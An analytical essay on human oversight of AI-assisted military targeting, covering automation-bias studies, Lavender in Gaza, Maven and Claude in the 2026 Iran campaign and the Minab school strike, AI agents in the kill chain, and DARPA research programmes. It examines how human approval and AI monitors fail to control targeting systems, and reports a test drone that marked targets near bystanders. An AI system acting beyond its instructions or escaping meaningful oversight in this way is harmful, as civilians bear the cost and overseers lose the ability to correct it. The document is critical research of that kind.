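An auditor can confirm from a signature that a person approved a target as the procedure requires. That makes the approval formal, but it is effective only if that person would probably have rejected a wrong target. Judging this requires evidence of what happens when the machine is wrong, which a record of approvals does not provide.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. An officer who checks only a target's sex can decide and intervene, since he is free to reject the name. The loop fails at sensing, because he has no information that distinguishes a militant from the militant's brother, so giving him more authority would not help.

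Cursory human approval can also become the accepted standard. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that what counts as enough human control depends partly on what militaries habitually do, regardless of what states declare. People still authorise attacks in all three kinds of system the paper examines (air defences, loitering munitions and decision-support software), but speed and complexity reduce the quality of their control. If no one objects to a 20-second check in one war, other militaries can later cite it as normal practice.

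### Experiments on catching a machine's errors

Even a reviewer with good information may not use it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports a classic experiment in which 80 students performed a simple flight simulation. All of them had gauges they knew were reliable. Some also had a computer aid that reported problems and recommended responses, and was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

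Approving a wrong name on a target list is the second kind of error. The students made it with the contrary evidence on the screen, while the officers Abraham interviewed said nobody required them to look at the evidence they had. But the students were working in a simulator, with little training and nothing at stake.

Horowitz and Kahn tested a military task on a much larger group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures, then showed some of them advice from either a human analyst or an AI and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence and whether the adviser was described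 as highly competent also made a difference. This is worrying for a military because a short introductory course might leave people with just enough knowledge to rely on AI too much. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and were not under pressure from a commander to find more targets.

Holbrook and colleagues tested the decision to kill more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments with 558 people, participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The task was deliberately uncertain, so it was reasonable to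 give a second opinion some weight, but participants gave far too much weight to random advice.

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. Radiologists see many more confirmed diagnoses than targeting officers see confirmed identities, so there is little reason to expect the officers to do better.

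### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training helps with some errors. In a 2000 follow-up, *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues found that warning participants about automation bias led them to follow fewer wrong recommendations but didn't help them notice problems that the aid had failed to report. Adding a second person didn't help with either kind of error.

In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult a chatbot's suggestions on six cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. That group scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the group given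 unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not stop the planted errors from lowering the doctors' scores.

Holding people accountable for the quality of their decisions seems to work better. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found that participants made fewer errors when they had to justify their accuracy or overall performance. In Gaza, by contrast, a member of the Israeli targeting unit told +972 Magazine that staff were judged by how many targets they produced.

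The effort required to reject a suggestion also affects how well people check it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Requiring some of them to correct each error they flagged made them more likely to let wrong suggestions through.

Some evidence suggests that delay helps when people use the time to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made 199 participants wait for the AI's answer, ask for it, or commit to their own answer first. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation did, though people liked them less. A targeting officer could similarly judge the raw intelligence before seeing Lavender's score. This would take far longer than 20 seconds and lose some of the speed the army adopted the software for.

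Explaining an AI's recommendation does not always help people judge it. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance in maze puzzles when they made the answer easy to verify. An explanation such as "high score because of phone contacts" would not make a target easy to verify, because the officer would still have to find out who was carrying the phone.

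To catch an error, the reviewer needs independent evidence from a source that can be right when the software is wrong. A second program that reads the same phone records will tend to repeat the mistake, much as two Patriot batteries in 2003 reported the same false missile. A recent sighting of the target would be better. But the students in the flight simulator often ignored their independent gauges, so a procedure would have to require reviewers to consult the evidence and record what they found.

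### Whether people would do better without the machine

People working without software also kill the wrong people. B., the officer who called himself a stamp of approval, still trusted the statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone there had lost someone on 7 October, he said, and "the machine did it coldly". Software is not subject to the grief, fatigue and wish for revenge that lead people to make errors.

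Human correction can also make a good system worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn concludes that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. The example is convincing because engineers can see at once whether an aircraft has taken off safely and can measure the computer's record over thousands of launches. With target lists, though, the military may never learn whether the man inside a bombed house was a militant.

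The wider evidence is mixed. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. A quick human check could therefore add errors to a very accurate system, or fail to correct the errors of a poor one.

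A fair test for targeting would use old cases in which later evidence, such as captured membership records, established who the person was. Some analysts would judge the cases without software, with as much time as they wanted. Others would get Lavender's mark and 20 seconds, and a third group would get the mark, half an hour and the raw intelligence. The researchers would also score the software alone. In each condition they would count both the civilians wrongly approved as targets and the militants missed, because a reviewer could avoid approving any civilians by rejecting everyone.

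The result would also have to account for the number of names produced. Suppose that unaided analysts are wrong 20% of the time, twice Lavender's reported error rate, but can produce only 500 names. They would wrongly mark 100 people, while the software would wrongly mark 3,700. A system with a lower error rate can still make far more mistakes in total if it produces more names. Whether the additional strikes were worth making is a separate question from accuracy.

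The Israeli military has already done a small part of this test, using a sample of several hundred names to measure how often the software was right. Nothing in the officers' accounts suggests that anyone mixed known errors into the list to see how many the reviewers would catch, which the army could have done without striking anyone.

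## Targeting software in the 2026 American campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. In the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, staff used a program called the Maven Smart System to find and process targets, and people approved the strikes. A strike on the first day hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The American campaign is a test of the fourth threshold, at which software sets the pace of a whole campaign while people approve its outputs.

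### What Maven does and what people approve

Maven combines satellite pictures, drone video and intelligence reports in one program. The Pentagon launched it in 2017, and the American company Palantir supplies the current software. According to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline carried, Maven can recommend targets and suggest how much force to use, given the aircraft and people available.

At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. AI programs label objects in the incoming images, and users can check the labels. Staff then plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging. This cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Senior officials told Klare (2026,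 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*) that the military used Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, supply some of Maven's information. One of them is Anthropic's Claude. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

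It is unclear what "target identification" involved. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces struck about the same number that day, so either staff accepted nearly every suggestion or someone has confused the two figures. According to heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing targets. Amnesty International USA noted that Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software for this.

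Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, Defense One (2026) reports. Palantir told the BBC that "there's always a human in the loop", but described this as "the current set-up". The software could already leave people very little to do beyond approving targets. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that after a person approves a target, the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier did this from a phone or tablet.

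The directive on autonomous weapons does not cover advisory software like Maven. According to Reuters, the deputy defense secretary ordered in a letter of 9 March 2026 that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, a status that secures its long-term use.

### Whether software set the pace

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and more than 2,000 by 5 March. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, described this as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after one month at 13,000. That is about 430 a day, almost the same as Israel's average in the first 35 days in Gaza, though the two militaries may count targets differently.

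Outsiders can check little of this. Medill, an American journalism school, counted eight Pentagon press briefings in the nearly six weeks of the bombing campaign, compared with 40 in the first five weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Cooper said that AI let planners do hours or days of work in seconds, but human commanders seem to have made the decision to strike so many targets so quickly. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes an order in the last days of February for an extensive assault. According to the summary, the order left staff far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars, and using Maven made it possible for them to keep up.

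It is hard to know how much slower the campaign would have been without Maven. By Cooper's comparison, American forces operated at about half this scale in 2003 without any of these tools, so the gain may be closer to a doubling than to the collapse of decision time that Allen and Husain predicted. But planners in 2003 had many months to prepare, which makes the older method look less effective in this comparison.

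Some evidence suggests that commanders stopped asking how many targets the war required. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", yet O'Connor describes Iran as still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

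Commanders made the mistake of measuring progress by their target lists long before AI. O'Connor recalls similar remarks about running short of targets from an American general in Korea and a defense secretary during the war in Afghanistan. Software probably let commanders finish the list sooner, but did not cause the mistake.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school during lessons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian state media had earlier reported 182. The same article reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles, while the Associated Press (2026) wrote in July of "at least one" American missile.

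The school building had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the compound, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school had a sports field painted on the asphalt, blue and pink walls and, according to Air Force Times, its own website.

None of this reached the American target list. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, according to people cited in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* who knew the preliminary findings of the military's investigation. Officers at Central Command reportedly used the old data to set coordinates without checking them against recent images.

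Good evidence from several sources supports the claims that the United States was responsible and that the record was outdated. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's own damage assessment had pointed to an American strike, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. But the government had not directly accepted blame by July, and the Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November.

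Other details come from anonymous officials and could change if the report appears:

- In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded it in a system with no connection to the main target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, The Decoder adds, but nobody updated the database.
- Before the war, Hegseth had ordered cuts of about 90% to the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site.
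- Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on some targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said they did so for "expediency".

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime and judged that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that it did not consider the mission's report credible.

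### Whether AI contributed to the mistake

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. The false label was in an official database years before the war, and Semafor's sources blame the people who maintained and used the database. According to Crust News, which cites Bloomberg, the unreleased Pentagon report lists "overreliance on AI" alongside flawed intelligence and old imagery. Both accounts could be true if people created the error and then trusted software to catch it.

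Reports conflict on whether the software flagged the outdated intelligence on Minab. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. According to Erfan's summary, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information on Minab, and it did not. The first account implies that commanders ignored a warning, and the second that they took the lack of one as reassurance. CNN and Bloomberg may be describing different programs, or an alert may have given the record's age while nothing pointed out that the building now looked like a school.

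Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. Staff had reportedly assumed that Maven already did this kind of check. The addition doesn't prove that the earlier software failed, since a company can improve a product that worked as designed.

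The school might have been hit even without AI, because slower reviews in the preceding years had also missed the change, and reviewers who saw only the old file had little reason to doubt it. Defense One argues that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate each step, which is plausible for the final days before the war. But more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to obtain a current picture.

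There was no military need for so short a review, because the school was a fixed building and the United States chose when to start the war. At an illustrative half hour per target, 50 analysts could have compared old and new images of the first day's 1,000 targets in ten hours. Some targets would need much longer, but this check was small compared with the scale of the operation.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is failing to check the results afterwards, no matter who made the decision. The third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts study all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike, though another official said the separate investigation was meant to replace this stage. Central Command also shared what investigators had learned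 from interviews with only a handful of officers while American strikes continued. Commanders may therefore have kept using the same process without knowing how it had failed.

### The hearing of September 2026 and the Pentagon's position

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions, Oliverio reported. The Minab case supports their claim to the extent that a person there, as in Gaza, could follow the procedure and still not know what the missile would hit.

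Some lawmakers have asked whether automation bias contributed to the strike, according to CNN (2026). In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked how analysts can report doubts about a target, what review follows, and why the school stayed on the list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should be removed. A military could satisfy a rule requiring human approval without having a good answer to any of the letter's questions.

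The Pentagon says that people select the targets and AI helps them do it well. Cooper said in March that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Commanders remain legally responsible for limiting civilian casualties, even when they use the software's recommendations. The reporting on Minab does not contradict the claim that people made the decisions. Speed is easy to measure, but Cooper's claim that the decisions were smarter is much harder to support because the military has not published an error rate for the campaign.

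### Agents that decide what to look for

The Pentagon wants software to take on more of the work before approval. Its January 2026 AI strategy calls for AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Such an agent combines a language model with tools such as databases and sensors. It plans, acts, examines the result and repeats until it meets its goal.

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that some AI agents that combine and interpret battlefield data are incompatible with human control, even if a person approves every strike. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have got with these agents, so the argument is mostly about systems now in development.

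In one of the paper's examples, a commander believes that a hostage is on one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. Four features make the agent useful:

- Initiative: it can send another sensor to look, or decide that it has enough evidence and need not ask anyone.
- Interpretation: it can read a little blue in three camera feeds as the hostage's clothing.
- Goal-directedness: it divides the task into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes.
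- Dynamic memory: it uses past cases to judge new ones, and might accept weaker evidence because shade once altered a vehicle's colour.

Each feature also has the machine make a judgment that an analyst would otherwise make. Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation for a strike. Forces usually hit one target rather than another mainly because of the evidence someone gathered and how they interpreted it. If an agent gathered and interpreted the evidence, its choices explain the result better than the human approval does.

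Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out evidence of an alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. Similarly, the analyst's note on Minab never reached the commanders.

However, the police officer is a person, and so were the analysts who handled the Minab file. Commanders have always depended on staff to decide what to show them, so filtering alone does not make agents unacceptable. But investigators can ask an analyst why a note went into the wrong system. With an agent, they would need a record of which sources it never opened and why, and a language model's own explanation of its choices may not be reliable.

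### Whether orders given beforehand are enough

Defenders of such agents can reply that people still exercise judgment before the agent starts, when developers design and test it and commanders set its objectives and rules. Horowitz makes a similar argument for weapons that nobody can contact after launch. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide every step, but argues that an agent that rewrites its sub-goals and draws on a changing memory can move too far from its original instructions. Neither the developer's intent nor the commander's would then "sufficiently explain" what happened.

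That test is too strict. Even when human staff carry out a commander's intent, that intent is rarely enough to explain the outcome. Davidovic's own minimum standard is lower, and detailed orders could meet it.

An agent told to find naval targets around Minab would have to decide which buildings belong to the base, how old an image may be and whether a painted sports field is a sign of civilian use. The commander's order would explain why the agent searched the area, but not why it listed the school as a target. A rule against striking any building unless there is an image of it from the past 30 days leaves the agent less to interpret. Ordinary code can check the date and block any target that fails the rule, without using a language model. Davidovic recommends safeguards of this kind, which the agent cannot reinterpret.

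Rules written in advance also have to bind the people who wrote them. If CNN's sources are right, the military already had automatic warnings about old intelligence, and commanders went ahead despite them because they were in a hurry. An agent that followed its instructions perfectly would not have prevented that.

Davidovic thinks the agent processes too much for anyone to follow while it works, so another AI system would have to monitor it. The human supervisor would then judge whether the monitor works, which is a different task from judging whether a building is a school.

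Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, agree that human authority moves towards design and authorisation, and add that it becomes harder to say who is responsible. They overstate the existing protection by reading Directive 3000.09 as requiring human involvement in every operational engagement. Their more useful warning is that the military may assess a strike's result with the same data that led to it, so an agent that had listed the school as a naval building could record its destruction as a success.

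Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and wants governments to stop treating a final signature as a main safeguard. Davidovic recommends more effort on testing and on limiting how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. An agent could also help prevent a strike like the one on Minab, because the school's website and the satellite images were available to anyone who looked. A military could assign one agent solely to search for reasons not to attack, and require a named officer to answer its objections before the strike.

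## DARPA's attempt to build machines that weigh context and consequences

At the fifth threshold, the machine judges what a signal means in context and what an attack would cause. Since 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), has run programmes to build and test machines that make more of these judgments. The programmes have produced software that imitates a chosen person's priorities, and a test that revealed that a drone failed to account for bystanders it could detect. No published result comes close to showing that a machine can reliably decide when to attack.

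### Three waves of AI

In Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, John Launchbury, who ran one of DARPA's offices, divides AI into three waves. In the first, which includes tax software, experts write rules by hand. These systems reason well from the facts they receive, but they can't learn or make sense of the outside world. In 2004 DARPA held a 150-mile desert race for driverless cars, and no car got further than eight miles, partly because their vision systems could not tell a shadow from a rock.

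Five cars finished the next year, after their builders had turned to machine learning. This approach, statistical learning, is the second wave. A neural network starts with random calculations and produces wrong answers. Training adjusts the calculations slightly towards the right answer, tens of thousands of times, until the network can separate one category from another. Launchbury calls such systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". In one case, an engineer altered a picture of a panda in a way no person would notice, and a vision system classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

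Third-wave systems would adapt to context by building models that explain what they perceive. A second-wave system may need 50,000 examples to learn handwritten digits, whereas a third-wave system with a model of how a hand moves across the page might need one or two. A third-wave system could also explain that a picture shows a cat because of the ears, paws and fur. A DARPA deputy director later labelled the three waves "describe", "recognize" and "explain", according to DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019).

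Second-wave systems are data-driven, and they tend to fail when conditions differ from their training data. If every radar truck in the training photographs stands on sand and every farm truck on grass, the network may partly learn to recognise sand. It will then do well on more photographs from the same collection but badly once the radar moves to a green valley. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a call for research proposals, attributes such failures to fitting the data without representing what produced them, and to treating each observation as unrelated to the others. Engineers can retrain the network on its failures, but this may not remove the defect or help in the next unfamiliar place.

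### The white van, with numbers

Michael Santoro, a management professor, describes what he calls the white van problem in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers know little else. Any white van they see may be harmless or full of explosives. Santoro gives no figures, so all the numbers below are invented.

Suppose that 2% of the white vans in a district are hostile, so that out of 10,000 vans, 200 are hostile and 9,800 are harmless. The first cue is that a van lingers near a checkpoint, which 80% of hostile vans and 10% of harmless ones do. So 160 hostile vans and 980 harmless ones linger. Lingering is eight times as common among hostile vans, but a lingering van has only a 14% chance of being hostile because most vans are harmless.

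The second cue is an informant's warning, which applies to 70% of hostile vans and 5% of harmless ones. If it is independent of the first, 112 hostile vans and 49 harmless ones show both cues, and the chance that such a van is hostile rises to 70%. Multiplying the starting odds by the strength of each cue gives the same result: (2/98) × (80/10) × (70/5) is about 2.3 to 1, or 70%.

A data-driven system would apply the rates it learned in training wherever it went. A context-aware system would change them to suit the situation.

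| Situation | What changes | Chance of hostility with both cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | Nothing | 70% |
| A district with no recent attacks | 0.2% of vans are hostile, not 2% | 18% |
| The morning after an ambush nearby | 10% of vans are hostile | 93% |
| Market day, when many drivers stop near the checkpoint | 40% of harmless vans linger, not 10% | 36% |

The calculation also fails if the cues are linked. An informant with no inside knowledge might report half of the harmless vans that linger, and no other harmless vans. The warning would still apply to 5% of all harmless vans, so checking each cue separately would reveal nothing wrong. But 490 harmless vans would now show both cues, and the chance that a van showing both is hostile would be 19%, while a system that assumed the cues were independent would still report 70%.

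Something similar may have happened to Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes how, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported enemy movement and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were among the wounded. The three sources agreed, but soldiers who expect the enemy are more likely to see a moving figure as the enemy, so the reports may have been much less independent than they seemed.

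### The same 70% on an empty road and beside a school

Even with an accurate probability, a consequence-aware system would need to compare the likely results of each action before choosing one. Suppose the van carries two people and, if it is hostile and gets through, will kill ten soldiers. A drone can follow the van until its purpose is clear and strike it later, away from other people, but has a 10% chance of losing it. A missile fired beside the school would kill 15 people nearby, whoever is in the van.

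| Action | Expected civilian deaths, empty road | Expected civilian deaths, beside the school | Expected deaths of soldiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire now | 0.6 | 15.6 | 0 |
| Follow the van | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Let it go | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Beside the school, following the van is clearly better. On the empty road, firing and following score almost equally, and the choice depends on how much a civilian's death counts compared with a soldier's, which no sensor can determine. Firing scores slightly higher if the two count the same, but following scores higher if a civilian's death counts more than about 1.2 times as much.

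The law may also prohibit an attack that the calculations support. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a 30% chance of being wrong is substantial doubt.

### AI Next and ANSR

DARPA announced AI Next in 2018 and pledged $2 billion to it. It was a funding campaign, so it has no single result to judge. The money went towards making second-wave systems more robust, finding new uses for them and exploring the third wave. A related scheme offered up to $1 million each for small 18-month projects, according to Defense One's *Inside the Pentagon's Plan to Make Computers ‘Collaborative Partners’*.

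ANSR was a more direct attempt at a context-aware machine. Its researchers combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic, an approach called neuro-symbolic AI. In one design from the 2022 call, the training procedure adjusts a network to fit the data, then searches for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations or short programs, that could have produced the same data. It repeats both steps until the combination stops changing.

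The programme's main task is reconnaissance in a crowded city. A soldier marks an area, and a drone explores it without further help, distinguishing friendly, hostile and neutral people. The drone would also carry a payload for "effects", a military term that usually means an attack or jamming, and a human on the loop would control its use. DARPA aimed for a tenfold improvement over existing systems, with performance falling by less than 5% when the people and objects in a scene changed.

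Keno, Pioch and colleagues built the test environment and produced more than 9,000 scenarios for the first evaluation, which *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) describes. In one kind of task, a drone has to find a particular blue Chevrolet in an area with several identical cars. The drone receives a description of the car's surroundings, such as a white garage to its right, and the probability that the car is in each part of the area. It must also stay out of certain zones at certain times. The task tests the use of context, but people write that context into the mission file beforehand. The task also ends when the drone finds the car, before any decision about what to do with it.

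Neither Keno and colleagues nor DARPA's programme page, *ANSR*, gives scores against the targets, so it is unclear how close the teams came. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* lists about $47 million for the programme over four budget years and says the sharp drop in the last year probably means it was nearly finished.

Some outside evidence favours the approach. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* summarises a study of robots solving a block puzzle, in which a hybrid system succeeded 95% of the time and the best purely neural model 34%. On an unfamiliar version with an extra block, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed. Marcus has long advocated hybrid systems. The puzzle also suits them unusually well because its rules are complete and never change, whereas an enemy who learns what the drone looks for will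 deliberately change the rules.

### CLARA, the successor of 2026

DARPA's next programme on these lines is Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, or CLARA. An amended call for proposals gave 22 June 2026 as the expected start date (DARPA, 2026). In a presentation on the programme, its manager, Grosof (2026), judges that machine learning, including language models, applies widely but offers weak assurance, while rule-based reasoning offers strong assurance but applies narrowly. CLARA is to combine them so that a computer can prove each conclusion and a person can follow the proof. The error rate must be no higher than that of the best existing systems.

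One of Grosof's examples is a rule for networks of sensors and weapons: "don't target if too close to school bus". He wants such rules built into the model rather than added around it. A proof could establish that the system obeyed the rule given its inputs, but not that it had identified the bus or measured its distance correctly. Someone would also still have to decide what distance counts as too close.

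The presentation also shows why linked cues are hard for this kind of reasoning. Describing every way 600 yes-or-no facts might depend on one another takes 2^600 numbers, far more than any computer can store. If the facts fall into 60 independent groups of ten, about 61,000 numbers are enough. But the designers then have to judge correctly which facts are independent, and they could easily be wrong about the informant and the lingering van.

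Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) are more sceptical of such sequences of programmes. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, they examined Pentagon funding calls from 2007 to 2023 and found that the Pentagon repeatedly praised recent progress and then named a remaining problem as grounds for more funding. ANSR in 2022 and CLARA in 2026 fit this pattern, since both were justified on the grounds that machine learning lacks assurance and that logic can supply it. However, a hard problem would also produce this sequence.

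### In the Moment: copying a person's priorities

DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with decisions on which experts disagree, starting with military triage (choosing which casualties to treat first). The programme's manager explains in I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* that conventional tests compare a machine's answers with agreed correct ones, which don't exist for these decisions. Researchers instead measure how closely the machine's choices match those of a particular trusted person.

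Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes one contractor's method. A language model scores each option on attributes that matter to decision-makers, and a separate statistical step picks the option that best fits the chosen decision-maker. *ALIGN* (2025) shows that changing the weight given to an attribute can change the decision. In its example, a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. The standard model chooses to treat the thief first, but when the researchers set it to give high weight to "moral desert", it chooses the other person and cites that person's greater "moral merit".

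In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested whether people trust a machine that shares their priorities, using 64 military medical staff. Participants had to delegate to one of two AIs, and in 85% of choices they picked the one tuned to match a person's priorities over the standard one. Because they had to delegate, this doesn't show that they would rather delegate than decide for themselves. Participants tended to trust a machine more when it was more similar to them, but the link was weak, with a correlation of about 0.22, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

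The larger difficulty is that a machine can agree with a person and still be wrong. Two of the four attributes in the study are how strongly someone favours patients from their own unit and how far they consider a patient morally responsible for the situation. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so a machine that copied either preference could break the law. A targeting system tuned in this way to a commander who cared little about civilian deaths would copy that attitude too.

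The programme has since moved away from the battlefield. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) describes a planned second phase on mass casualties, but Kitware reports that this phase now covers cybersecurity.

### ASIMOV and a drone that ignored bystanders

DARPA's ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a machine is to handle it. The program does not build autonomous systems (DARPA, *ASIMOV*). DARPA awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024).

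*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a DARPA-funded benchmark with the same aim. It breaks five principles, such as reliability, into 135 things that a simulator can record, for example whether a drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the frames that show it. The easiest condition in each trial sets its difficulty, from 0 to 100, so a drone that spots a vehicle from high up but in light rain gets credit only for light rain. If the drone passes, its score is the trial's difficulty. The share of tests it passes is a separate figure called confidence.

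The team tried the benchmark on a drone that searches an area for targets such as a mobile radar. In 215 simulated set-ups, the drone classified vehicles and bystanders well and usually completed its mission. It was poor at refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in the easy scenarios. The team concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where bystanders are likely.

This result is the most informative from any of the programmes because it separates recognising civilians from acting on their presence. The drone would have passed a test of recognition alone. But it used a simple algorithm that the team wrote to demonstrate the benchmark, so its failure is weak evidence of what the best systems could do.

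The scoring has a flaw that matters if officials come to rely on it. In the paper's worked example, a drone passes all three tests on its first run and scores 30. On the second run it fails the easiest test and scores 50, because only passed tests count towards the score. Its confidence falls from 100% to about 67%, but someone would have to read both numbers to notice the failure. Some of the "ethical difficulty" is also just poor visibility. Fog, for example, makes a vehicle harder to see but does not make it harder to decide whether to fire beside a school.

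### How far language models have overtaken the scheme

Launchbury described the three waves in 2017, before large language models. Forecast International puts these models in the second wave because they learn statistical associations from huge amounts of data. That correctly describes how they work, but they can now do much of what Launchbury assigned to the third wave. His second-wave systems had little sense of context, could not carry knowledge from one field to another and needed enormous numbers of examples for each task. In DARPA's In the Moment program, language models needed only a few examples to adapt to a person's way of making decisions. A model that learns it is market day can treat a lingering van as less suspicious even if nobody wrote a rule about markets.

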